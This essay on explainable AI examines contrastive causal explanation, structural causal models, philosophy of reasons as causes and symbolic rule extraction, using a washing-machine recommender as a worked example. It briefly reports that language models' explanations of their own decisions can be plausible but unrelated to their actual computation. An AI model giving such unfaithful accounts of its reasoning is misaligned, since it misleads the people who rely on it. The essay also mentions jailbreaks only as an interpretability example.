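# Does Causal Explanation Need Symbols? What It Would Take for an AI System to Say Why It Chose One Action over Another

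## What is asked when someone asks why an AI chose one action over another

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of how AI systems can make their decisions understandable to people. In many of the cases it deals with, someone wants to know why a system took one action when it could have taken another. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) describes a passenger in a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck and stays there. The passenger cannot tell whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to overtake or dealing with a technical fault.

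Some people argue that a large class of AI systems can never properly explain why they chose one action over another. To explain a choice, they say, is to state what caused it, and only abstract symbols, like those used in logic, algebra and computer programs, can represent causes. In their view, a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, stores what it has learned as numbers and contains no such symbols. They conclude that it cannot explain its own choices, however fluent its sentences. Critics reject one step or another of this argument, and some of them accept a role for symbols but a much smaller one. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a person who asks for an explanation wants to know and what would count as an answer.

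### Why this rather than that

Any event has many causes, and most of them make poor explanations. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defended the view that to explain an event is to give a cause of it, and in *Making a Difference* he asked which cause to give. A spark and the oxygen in the air both cause a fire, but people normally cite only the spark. The right cause to cite also depends on who is asking. A peasant in India may explain a famine there by the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. The lack of food reserves may explain why the famine happened in India rather than in some other country.

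A question of the form "why A rather than B?" is a contrastive question. B is the foil, the alternative the questioner had in mind. When the question is about an AI, the foil is the action the system did not choose.

A standard example is the philosopher David Lewis's choice to visit Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis proposed that a good explanation cites a cause of his going to Monash that would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, had he gone there. The invitation from Monash passes this test, but his wish to be among good friends fails because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objected that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass but would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton's Difference Condition therefore requires a cause of what happened and the absence of anything corresponding to it in the case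 of the foil, the alternative that did not happen.

The philosopher Dennis Temple gave the foil a smaller role, holding that "why P rather than Q?" only asks why P happened and Q did not. Lipton replied with the example of a race that Johnson won at high altitude. If Johnson and Williams are high-altitude specialists and Christie is not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Johnson's win meant that neither rival won, so if Temple were right, the same answer should explain both contrasts.

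A more serious objection comes from the philosophers of science Van Bouwel and Weber, who accept contrastive questions but deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. Someone who asks out of curiosity may want the whole causal chain that led to a fact. They say people typically ask contrastive questions when they expected something else. The objection makes little difference for questions put to an AI system, since the passenger behind the truck expected the car to move.

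The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this philosophy into AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. His first finding was that explanations are contrastive. He also noted the practical difficulty that people often leave the foil unsaid. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a bad answer when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would have been a reason to do either. An AI system that has to answer "why did you do that?" must first infer the foil or ask what it is.

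The foil makes the answer shorter. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, a more formal paper than Lipton's of the same title, imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. In its simplified table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger; a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings cannot fully explain why the program labelled it a bee, but can correctly explain why it chose "bee" rather than "fly".

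Even then several causes may be left over, and people pick among them. Miller's review includes considerable evidence on how they do this. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a short story in which a Mr Jones dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. A later analysis counted over 20 events and 30 causes in the story. Asked to complete an "if only" sentence, readers who learned that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home tended to undo the route, while those who learned that he had left early tended to undo the early departure. When asked to put themselves in the place of the teenager's family, people more often undid something the teenager had done. These results suggest that people look for an abnormal cause, and that where they look depends on whose perspective they take. In other studies, they preferred deliberate acts to accidents. Miller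 concludes that a program which prints out its whole causal chain has not yet explained anything to a lay user. The user still has to find the one or two causes that answer the question.

### A worked example

In a constructed example small enough to check by hand, a system recommends washing machines. It rescales each attribute of a machine to run from 0 to 1 across its range, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and picks the machine with the higher score. Noise has a weight of −3 and price a weight of −1, so both lower a machine's score, noise more than price. Energy rating has a weight of 0. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) instilled scoring rules of this kind in language models as hidden preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) builds on such a set-up and uses washing machines as an example.

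| Attribute | Range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40 to 80 dB | −3 | 50 dB (scaled: 0.25) | 70 dB (scaled: 0.75) | +1.5 |
| Price | 200 to 1,000 | −1 | 800 (scaled: 0.75) | 400 (scaled: 0.25) | −0.5 |
| Energy rating | 0 to 1 | 0 | better | worse | 0 |
| Score | | | −1.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

The system picks A, the dearer and quieter machine. A customer who expected the cheap one asks why A rather than B.

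To answer in causal terms, one can write the system as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model. Here they specify which two machines are on offer, and this determines the noise, price and energy rating of each. The model's equations compute two scores from these attributes, and a last equation computes the choice from the scores.

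An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In Miller's formal treatment, which follows the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Working it out means starting from the actual case, making the intervention and running the equations again.

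The system would have chosen B if B had been quieter than about 56.7 dB. A's total is −1.5 and B loses 0.25 points for its price, so B wins if it loses less than 1.25 points for noise, which happens when its scaled noise is below about 0.417. If B had cost only 200, the lowest price in the range, it would have scored −2.25 and still lost. If A had cost 1,000, it would have scored −1.75 and still won. A would also have won with both changes at once. So noise, not price, made the difference between A and B, although price entered both scores.

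This gives a causal explanation, which in this discussion means an answer that names something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. It also shows two ideas that are easy to confuse. The foil is an alternative outcome, here the choice of B, while the counterfactual changes a cause, here the noise that B makes. Some authors use "counterfactual" for both, so Miller's review distinguishes the two terms.

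The example is easier than most real cases because few systems that people ask about express their reasons as a sum. Lipton left open what an explanation requires when several differences between the two sides work in opposite directions, as noise and price do here. Because this system adds up its reasons, subtraction is enough to resolve the question in this case. Noise gave A a lead of 1.5 points, and price reduced that lead by 0.5.

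A second true answer is that A wins because noise has a larger weight than price, since A and B differ by half the range on both. If the weight on noise had been smaller in magnitude than the weight on price, B would have won with both machines unchanged. A customer will probably want to hear about the machines, and the system's developer about the weights. Nashed and Goldman build their causal models of decision-making agents to give either sort of answer. They treat the event to be explained as a pair, "the agent took this action" and "the agent did not take that one", and search for its causes among the features of the situation, or among the rewards, probabilities and values the agent used to decide.

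The test "would the outcome have changed?" fails in some cases. Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, describes a walker who gets soaked by rain and also splashed by a passing car. If either the rain or the car had been absent, the other would still have made the walker wet, so neither passes the test, though surely both are causes. Halpern's notion of an actual cause, as Chen presents it, solves this by allowing the questioner to change something else first. If the car is taken away, the outcome does depend on the rain. The number of such changes, n, also gives a measure of how responsible a cause is, 1/(1 + n). With one car the rain has a responsibility of 1/2, and with ten cars 1/11. In the washing machine case no prior change is needed, so B's noise has a responsibility of 1.

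### Three levels of causal question

Miller sorts the questions people ask AI systems using three levels of causal reasoning described by Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. Questions at the lowest level, association, are about what else is likely given what one has observed. Questions at the second level, intervention, are about what would happen if one changed the situation. Questions at the highest level, the counterfactual, are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different. Miller places why-questions at this highest level and adds that answering them draws on the two lower ones.

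The shop example shows why the levels matter. Suppose quiet machines also tend to be efficient. In the shop's records, machines with good energy ratings will then be chosen more often than those with bad ones, and anyone relying on this association will wrongly conclude that the system favours efficiency. An intervention that changes only the energy ratings corrects the mistake. The system makes the same choices as before, because it gives energy ratings zero weight. The counterfactual level concerns this customer and these two machines. A would still have been chosen if its energy rating had been worse.

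An experimenter can carry out some interventions without knowing how the system works internally. The tool ReX, developed by Hana Chockler of King's College London and her colleagues, feeds an image classifier many slightly altered copies of a picture and records how the label changes. It then keeps just enough of the pixels most responsible for the label for the classifier to give that label again. For a picture of a peacock, Chen reports, those might be the pixels of the tail. Text is harder to alter in this way because covering a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, whereas covering the background of a photograph leaves the peacock in place. Chockler said in 2024 that her team had not yet solved this problem for language models.

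### Symbols and learned representations

In the scoring rule above, "noise" is a symbol, meaning a discrete token with a fixed identity that rules can combine with other tokens and that can stand for any member of a class. It means the same thing in every sum in which it appears, and it applies to machines that nobody has built yet as well as to A and B. A programmer could also reuse it in a new rule, such as "never recommend a machine above 65 dB to someone who lives in a flat".

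Suppose a neural network has learned from examples alone to make the same choices as the scoring rule, so that the two could be indistinguishable from the outside. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models this way, on lists of decisions that did not include the weights. Whatever such a network uses to keep track of loudness is a learned representation, a pattern of numbers inside the network that training has shaped and no person has designed. The pattern may be spread over thousands of numbers that also serve other purposes, and the network need not contain any one place where a person could read off "noise: −3".

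A language model can print the word "noise", which is a symbol. The dispute is over what must happen inside the system for that word to express causal knowledge. On one view, the system must work internally with something like the token in the scoring rule. On others, a pattern of numbers can serve the same purpose, or the token needs to appear only when the system talks to a person.

In his review, Miller proposes a position between these views. He thinks it would be difficult to explain a classification using the algorithm that produced it, so he would add "a more abstract symbolic model" alongside the algorithm to record which properties it detected and which categories it assigned. The system would consult this model of itself only when it needed to explain something. Miller allows that the model might only approximate the algorithm, so its account of a decision could differ from what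 the algorithm did.

### Faithful answers and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. The system in the shop gives energy use zero weight, so it would be false to tell the customer that it chose machine A because A uses less energy. The explanation would still sound right, because A does have the better rating and many people would buy it for that reason. Since the explanation is correct about the washing machines, finding the error requires examining the system, or changing the rating and seeing that the choice stays the same.

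People expect an explanation to leave some factors out, and it can do so without becoming inaccurate. "A is much quieter" omits price, which counted against A, but it is still faithful because noise made the difference. However, a customer who hears only about noise might wrongly assume that price played no part.

Miller separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. The energy answer would be a fair justification for buying A. He grants that explanations are sometimes meant to win a person's trust, and that their designers might then prefer a convincing but less likely account to the true one. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) are stricter in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, their review of the field for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They accept persuasion as a goal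 only if it results from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. Their rule is safer for anyone deciding whether to act on the system's advice, because a persuasive but false answer doesn't help that person spot a bad recommendation.

The distinction is especially important for language models because they produce plausible sentences about almost anything, including themselves. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind them. A model that had learned the scoring rule could tell the customer about energy simply because people who write about washing machines often do.

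### Four positions

There are four main positions on what a system needs to give the customer the answer about noise, and to give it because it is true. On the symbolic view, a system can explain its choices only if it represents their causes with abstract symbols, so a system with only learned representations cannot. Advocates of a symbolic interface hold that a system needs symbols to take advice from people and give them explanations, however it computes inside. A third group looks for the causal account within the learned network, by changing its internal states and checking whether a simple causal model predicts the results. The fourth position is that training can teach a network to state the reasons for its choices accurately.

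## The first step: that an explanation of a choice must be causal

The argument against learned networks begins with the premise that explaining a choice means stating what caused it. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes probably the strongest formal case for this premise. He complains that researchers have produced so many methods for explaining AI systems that they now rely on surveys of surveys, yet they still have no agreed way to tell which explanations are right. Karimi thinks there is a correct explanation to compare the methods with, though many researchers blame the problem on the lack of one. In his view, the correct explanation is whatever follows from the true causal model, however hard that model is to find.

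### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts what people ask about AI systems into six questions.

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal mechanisms function?
5. Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

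He places questions 1 and 2 at Pearl's level of association, 3 and 4 at the level of intervention, and 5 and 6 at the level of counterfactuals. "Why A rather than B?" draws on questions 5 and 6. He defines an answer to any of the six as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts.

His sufficiency theorem is that anyone with full access to the true model can answer all six questions. It assumes that there are no causal cycles or unmeasured common causes, and that the exogenous variables are well defined. In the proof, the equations and the probabilities of the exogenous values determine how often each combination of values occurs, which answers questions 1 and 2. Following the equations from the inputs through the intermediate variables to the outputs answers questions 3 and 4.

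Answering questions 5 and 6 takes three steps, which Pearl called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring from what happened which exogenous values must have been in place. Action is the intervention, and prediction is rerunning the equations with those exogenous values unchanged. Abduction was trivial for the washing machines because the shop knows the specifications of both. If the system had broken a tie by a random draw, we would first have to infer that the draw favoured A.

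In the necessity theorem, Karimi concludes that someone whose causal model is wrong in at least one equation, or in the probabilities of the exogenous values, will get at least one of the six questions wrong. He argues by contradiction. If this person answered every question correctly, their model would have to agree with the true model about all observations, interventions and counterfactuals, but Karimi argues that the error must show up in at least one of them.

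The most informative part of the proof deals with models that predict the same observations. Suppose three variables, X, Y and Z, vary together. X may cause Z, which in turn causes Y, or Z may cause both X and Y. Both structures can produce the same records, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish them. Setting X from outside can distinguish them, because Y will then change only if the first structure is correct.

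### How much the premises already contain

The necessity theorem follows in a single step from a definition and an assumption. The definition counts an answer as correct only if it matches the true model. Karimi also assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A wrong model therefore answers at least one question differently from the true model, and by definition that answer is incorrect. Someone who doubted that explanations have to be causal would reject the definition and have no reason to accept the theorem.

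The theorem also does not rule out a wrong model that gives correct answers to most questions. Suppose a technician in the shop believes the weight on price is −0.9 when it is −1. If only B's noise changes, the technician's model and the true one give different winners only when that noise is between 56 and about 56.7 dB. The technician can still correctly tell the customer that noise made the difference between A and B.

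The assumption that the questions separate all models is also demanding. If a programmer doubled every weight in the scoring rule, both scores would double and the higher one would stay higher. Changing the machines on offer would not reveal the doubling. Someone could detect it only by asking about the scores themselves, which few customers will do.

Karimi presents the result as a normative ideal and denies that it is a tautology. He compares it to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which would make the fewest possible errors if one knew the true probabilities. Researchers almost never have such a classifier, but it defines the limit that real ones approach. He accepts that he seems to be replacing one hard problem with another, since finding a causal model from data is very difficult. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and hidden common causes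 can lead to a wrong model. He would still rather researchers face that problem openly than publish more methods with no rigorous way to judge them.

The comparison explains why the ideal is useful, but an ideal for answering all six questions perfectly doesn't show what a good answer to one of them requires. Karimi concedes that correlational explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. His examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier's output is most sensitive to. He says that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the person wants to do with it. For example, an auditor checking whether a bank rejects more applicants from one district than another can start with an association.

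A person who asks why a system chose A rather than B wants to know what made the difference. Associations cannot settle that, as the energy ratings in the shop showed. This is a better reason than the theorem to accept the causal premise for such questions, and it requires much less than the complete true model.

Karimi also leaves open what form the causal knowledge must take. He calls structural causal models one principled framework among others, and he reports the criticism that they fit human thinking poorly. People reason about objects and forces and ask questions like "What if this object hadn't been there?", which are hard to express with a fixed list of variables.

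### The system's causes and the world's causes

"The true causal model" can refer to the world in which a system acts or to the system's own decision process. Karimi suggests sorting questions by which of the two they concern. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while a question about how much weight a system gives to income is about the system. For a neural network, the variables in the system's own causal model are the network's layers and outputs, and the particular input supplies the exogenous values.

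His argument for necessity does not always distinguish the two. He warns, for instance, that a hidden variable might affect both the inputs and the outputs of an AI model and create a misleading association between them. This is a serious danger for someone studying the world from records, but a much smaller one for someone who can run the model, because they can choose the input and observe the output.

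The question "Why A rather than B?" is primarily about the system. Suppose the shop's database mistakenly lists B at 70 dB when it makes only 50 dB. Although the figure is wrong, it made the system choose A. A customer who learns how quiet B is will know that the recommendation was bad, but must also learn about the database error to understand why the system made it.

Some questions require both causal models. A bank's system might tell a rejected applicant, "If your education level were higher, your loan would be approved." This is true of the system if changing only that entry on the form would reverse the decision, but it may be useless as advice. Karimi points out that earning a degree also affects a person's age and salary, so an applicant who returns with one will have a form that differs in several entries. Advising the applicant requires knowing how the system decides and also how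 education, age and salary affect each other in the world.

A system that plans ahead bases its choices on predictions about the world. The self-driving car behind the truck may be waiting because it predicts that the truck will soon move. That prediction is a state of the car, and it explains the waiting even if it turns out to be false. Whether the car was right to wait also depends on how trucks behave.

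This distinction weakens one argument that a network without causal knowledge can't explain its choices. A network may have learned nothing about what makes washing machines noisy, but it still has a causal structure of its own, because its later layers depend on earlier ones. An explanation of its choice has to describe that structure, though the network itself may not be able to do so.

### Reasons and causes

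People usually explain their choices by giving reasons, and philosophers have long argued about whether reasons are causes. In the middle of the twentieth century, many thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", which on their view does not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. The philosopher Donald Davidson did most to overturn this consensus with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". According to *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013), he held that explaining an intentional action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation.

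Speaks's (2004) course notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divide the argument into two claims. One is that a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally because he wants to, but he has no such attitude or belief about alerting burglars.

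Davidson's other claim is that such reasons cause actions. He observed that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". We therefore need to explain what separates the reason a person acted on from the reasons they merely had. Davidson's answer was that the person acted because of that reason, and he saw no real alternative to reading this "because" causally.

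The energy answer in the shop cites a reason of the second kind. We need Davidson's distinction, or an equivalent one, to say that it is wrong as an explanation.

Davidson's opponents objected that giving a reason only redescribes the action, whereas a cause must be a separate event from its effect. Davidson replied that we can describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, and the pain is still a separate event from the drilling.

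Later non-causalists took up Davidson's challenge to explain the "because" without appealing to causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their approaches, while calling the causal view dominant. Some hold that people explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to the agent. This does not solve Davidson's problem, because several reasons can make the same action intelligible. Others explain an action by its goal. Suppose a woman who needs milk and also wants some exercise walks to the shop. On this view, "she went in order to get milk" states the goal of her walk, and that statement does not reduce to one about which mental state caused her to move.

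The appeal to goals is a real alternative to Davidson's theory, but it makes little difference to what people should expect from an AI system. The natural way to find out whether the woman went for the milk is to ask whether she would have gone if she had known that the shop was closed. If she would have stayed at home, the answer "to get milk" depends on something that would have changed what she did, which is enough to make it a causal explanation in the broad sense used here. A non-causalist can accept this test and still deny that goals move people as one billiard ball moves another.

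In the draft paper *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that non-causalists have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal view on other grounds. People often do what they have reason to do. This is easy to explain if reasons cause actions, and otherwise looks like a huge coincidence. The argument supports a general connection between reasons and actions, but it cannot identify the reason behind a particular choice.

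Davidson's later example of a climber shows that it isn't enough for a reason to cause an action. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man hanging on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that they cause him to loosen his hold without choosing or intending to. Davidson therefore needs the reason to cause the action "in the right way", and Speaks notes that this is hard to spell out.

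Something similar could happen in the shop. Suppose any figure of 70 dB or more triggers a software fault that makes the system print the first machine on its list, which is A. Had B been quieter, the system would have worked normally and might have picked B. B's noise would then pass the simple counterfactual test, but it would be false to say that the system weighed the noise and preferred the quieter machine. A faithful explanation must also describe correctly how the cause led to the choice. A causal model that includes the two scores would reveal the error, because in the faulty case the noise does not affect the choice through them.

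### An explanation that cites no cause

Some good explanations may not be causal. *Mathematical Explanation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the philosopher Marc Lange's example of someone who cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three friends because 3 does not divide 23. It makes no difference how strong the person is, how the strawberries grew or what order they are handed out in. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) holds that such explanations work because the facts they cite are necessary in a stronger sense than ordinary causal laws. Even if physics had been different, 23 would not be a multiple of 3.

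*Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) discusses an objection by Craver and Povich that Lange's account allows explanations that run backwards. If someone failed to share some whole strawberries equally among three friends, however they tried, one can infer that the number was not a multiple of 3, but the failure does not explain why they had that number. Lange replies that in genuine cases the empirical facts are part of what defines the task. Having 23 strawberries and three friends is part of the task, but failing at it is not.

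Some choices do have non-causal explanations. Suppose a dispatch system assigns 23 identical parcels to three vans, giving eight to the first, eight to the second and seven to the third. Its manager asks why it didn't give them equal loads. The fact that 23 is not divisible by three fully explains this, because equal loads would have been impossible whatever the system's goals or training.

If the manager asks why the third van, rather than the first, got seven parcels, arithmetic no longer explains it. Both arrangements were possible, so something about the system or the vans must have made the difference. Likewise, −1.5 is necessarily greater than −2.5, but the washing machines had those scores only because of the weights and the specifications, all of which could have been different. An explanation therefore has to identify what decided between the alternatives, except in mathematical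 cases where the foil could not have happened.

### What evidence a causal claim needs

If an explanation of a choice is a causal claim about the system, it needs evidence that can support a causal claim. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. Under the paper's rule, evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The paper illustrates this with language models that refuse harmful requests, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply anyway.

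| Level | What the researcher does | What this supports | What this does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predicts refusals from the activity in one layer of the network | The layer's activity contains information about refusal | The model represents refusal in this layer |
| Intervention | Overwrites that activity and compares the outputs | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions | This layer is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
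| Counterfactual | Takes one successful jailbreak and asks what change inside the model would have led to a refusal | This change would have led to a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

The claim that BERT, an early language model from Google, "encodes" parts of speech is based on a simple classifier, known as a probe. Researchers trained the probe to read parts of speech such as noun and verb from BERT's internal activity, and it was right more than 97% of the time. This is evidence that the activity is associated with parts of speech, but it does not show that BERT uses them. Hewitt and Liang found that similar probes can also learn random labels with no linguistic content, so some of a probe's success may come from the probe itself. Other work found that how easily a probe can extract a property does not track how much the model relies on it. To show that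 BERT uses parts of speech, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether its predictions change.

Interventions can also mislead. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity during a run and measures how the output changes. If it changes, the replaced part can influence the behaviour. But the behaviour may not depend on that part alone, because another pathway may produce the same result, just as both the rain and the car made the walker wet. Joshi and colleagues therefore object to calling such a part "the" mechanism without ruling out alternatives.

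To see how common such gaps are, they ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Seven language models classified the claims, with some human checks. For 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it falls to 47% under a more cautious coding, the models agreed only moderately, and the scheme always placed a word like "encodes" at the top level, even though many researchers use it loosely. The study measures how readers might misunderstand a claim, and they warn against treating it as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

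Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers favour a more pragmatic standard, judging a method by whether it succeeds at well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success is useful only if it carries over to the situations people care about, and that nobody can tell when it will without causal knowledge. Their reply is strongest when a system will face unfamiliar cases. For a narrow and stable task, repeated testing may be enough to decide whether to rely on a system, though it would not explain why the system made a particular choice.

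That question is at the counterfactual level, where Joshi and colleagues think claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask whether it would have said "Rome" if its fifth layer had been in the state it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching in that state carries out only the action step, and that the researcher still needs a structural model to know what to hold fixed.

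This seems too strict for the raw numbers in a network. On Karimi's description, the exogenous values of a deterministic network are its input and any outside randomness. A researcher who has recorded both can rerun the same case with the fifth layer changed and see the result. But the difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. To say what a network would have recommended "if it had registered B as quieter", the researcher must know that the altered numbers stand for loudness and that nothing else the network represents changed with them.

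## The second step: that causal knowledge needs abstract symbols

It is hard to say what a neural network would have recommended if it had registered a machine as quieter, and some researchers attribute this to the network's lack of symbols. Many of them work on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

### The premises and who holds them

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

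1. To explain why a system chose A rather than B is to state what caused the choice.
2. Stating causes requires a representation that can answer what-if questions, both about interventions and about counterfactuals.
3. Only a representation built from abstract symbols can answer such questions.
4. A network that has only learned representations contains no such symbols.
5. Therefore such a network cannot explain its choices.

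The premises come from several writers, some of whom reject the conclusion. The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, combines premises 2 and 3. He defines an explicit description as one that lets people ask what a change would do without making the change, and concludes that such a description must be open to symbolic manipulation. The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, repeats his 2012 claim that deep learning techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships", such as those between diseases and their symptoms.

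Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, come closest to making the whole argument. They hold that a system must understand its actions before it can explain them, and that understanding requires knowledge bases that combine causal and correlational reasoning. They think generative AI is unexplainable and will remain so. However, they don't argue separately that causal knowledge has to be symbolic.

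BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, by the computer scientist Walid Saba, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning causes. It compares two robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication that hold for all numbers, while the other has learned from examples and looks for a similar one. In Saba's view, only the first can explain its answer or handle calculations unlike any it has seen.

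Garcez and his co-author Luís Lamb accept much of this but think the defect can be fixed. They argue in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) that researchers can extract symbols from a trained network, and that there is then no reason to doubt that the system can handle what-if questions. Marcus, who objects to deep learning on its own, also allows that a system might learn its symbols, and he points out that a network can be wired to carry out logic.

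Some of the evidence in these works is dated. Marcus cited a language model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, and the blog post cited GPT-4o and o1 failing at a sliding-tile puzzle. Later models may succeed at these tasks, so such examples can't show what all networks lack. Whether today's networks contain something like symbols is also an empirical question about premise 4. Premise 3 concerns what causal knowledge requires, and it depends on what symbols can do that numbers can't.

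### What symbols are supposed to add

One advantage is reach. A network trained on examples of the function f(x) = x may return roughly the right number for inputs like those it has seen. The formula is exact for every x. In a later paper that shares its main title with the one from 2020, Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, gives the example of a system that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. If someone can extract the general rule, it reads:

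GreaterThan(X, Y) and GreaterThan(Y, Z) → GreaterThan(X, Z)

The letters are variables, so the rule covers towers of any height. It also covers handwritten digits, although nothing in the picture of a 7 shows that 7 is greater than 3. This generality matters for causal knowledge because a counterfactual concerns a case that did not happen, and a representation tied to the cases in the training data would often not cover it.

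Extrapolating from a rule can mislead, though, when the rule is meant to explain a network. The scoring rule for washing machines gives a 100 dB machine a scaled noise of 1.5 and deducts 4.5 points. A network that learned to imitate the rule on machines between 40 and 80 dB may treat 100 dB differently. The rule would then give a definite but false account of the network's behavior. Garcez accepts that extrapolation requires a measure of how well the rules match the network, but a good match between 40 and 80 dB doesn't guarantee a good match at 100 dB.

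The second advantage is that extracted rules let an expert ask what-if questions about a network. Garcez supposes, for the sake of argument, that neural networks learn only correlations, as Pearl has claimed. If someone extracts a rule A → B, meaning that when one set of neurons is active, so is another, an expert can ask what would follow if B were false, what smallest change to A would bring the probability of B below 0.5, or whether B occurs only when A does. Garcez concludes that extraction can yield counterfactual explanations even of a network that learned only associations. He adds that these explanations make sense of the network but do not represent the world, which is a much harder task.

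The arrow alone cannot provide all this, because in logic A → B excludes only the case in which A is true and B is false. Garcez and Lamb quote one of Pearl's examples, that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well. Suppose that in some shop's records everyone who bought toothpaste also bought floss. "If toothpaste, then floss" is then a good symbolic rule, but we can't tell from it what would happen to floss sales if the shop gave toothpaste away. Pearl's complaint therefore applies to any program that learns from passively collected records, whether it stores what it learns as numbers or as rules.

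Garcez and Lamb can reply that their algorithm for extracting such rules works by querying the network, which they compare to Pearl's interventions. Those queries are a good reason to trust the rules as claims about the network, but writing the rules in symbols adds no further support. The same point weakens the inference marked by "hence" in Garcez's other paper. An engineer can run a copy of the network on an altered input to find out what a change would do, without making the change in the deployed system or writing down a rule first.

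The rule adds a compact summary of many such experiments, in terms that a person can check and reuse. The rule also makes possible the third advantage, a proof trace, which is a record of the rules a symbolic system applied, in order, to reach its result. Garcez and Lamb contrast this with a record of activity spreading through a network. Both records describe how the system produced its output, but only the proof trace does so in steps that someone could follow and dispute.

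### Extracting rules from a network

Suppose a network has learned to recommend washing machines exactly as the scoring rule does, for noise levels and prices within the usual ranges. An engineer who does not know the rule wants to describe the network in symbols. A common method is to feed the network many pairs of machines, record its choices, and fit a short set of rules or a decision tree to those choices. The result might be this pair of rules.

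- Rule 1: if one machine is at least 4 dB quieter than the other, recommend the quieter one.
- Rule 2: otherwise, recommend the cheaper one.

The next step is to measure fidelity, which is how often the extracted rules give the same output as the network. The benchmark is the network's output rather than the best choice for the customer, because the rules are supposed to describe the network, including its mistakes. In the scoring rule, one decibel is worth 60 units of price, so the network picks a quieter but more expensive machine if the difference in price is less than 60 times the difference in decibels. If noise and price vary independently and evenly over their ranges, the two extracted rules agree with the network on about 94% of pairs.

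For the customer's choice between A and B, the proof trace is: A is 20 dB quieter than B; 20 is at least 4; Rule 1 applies; recommend A. The trace correctly identifies noise as the deciding factor. The system can also use the rules to answer what-if questions, though less reliably.

| Case | Extracted rules | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The actual machines | A | A |
| B costs 200 | A | A |
| B makes 60 dB | A | A |
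| B makes 55 dB | A | B |
| B makes 52 dB | B | B |

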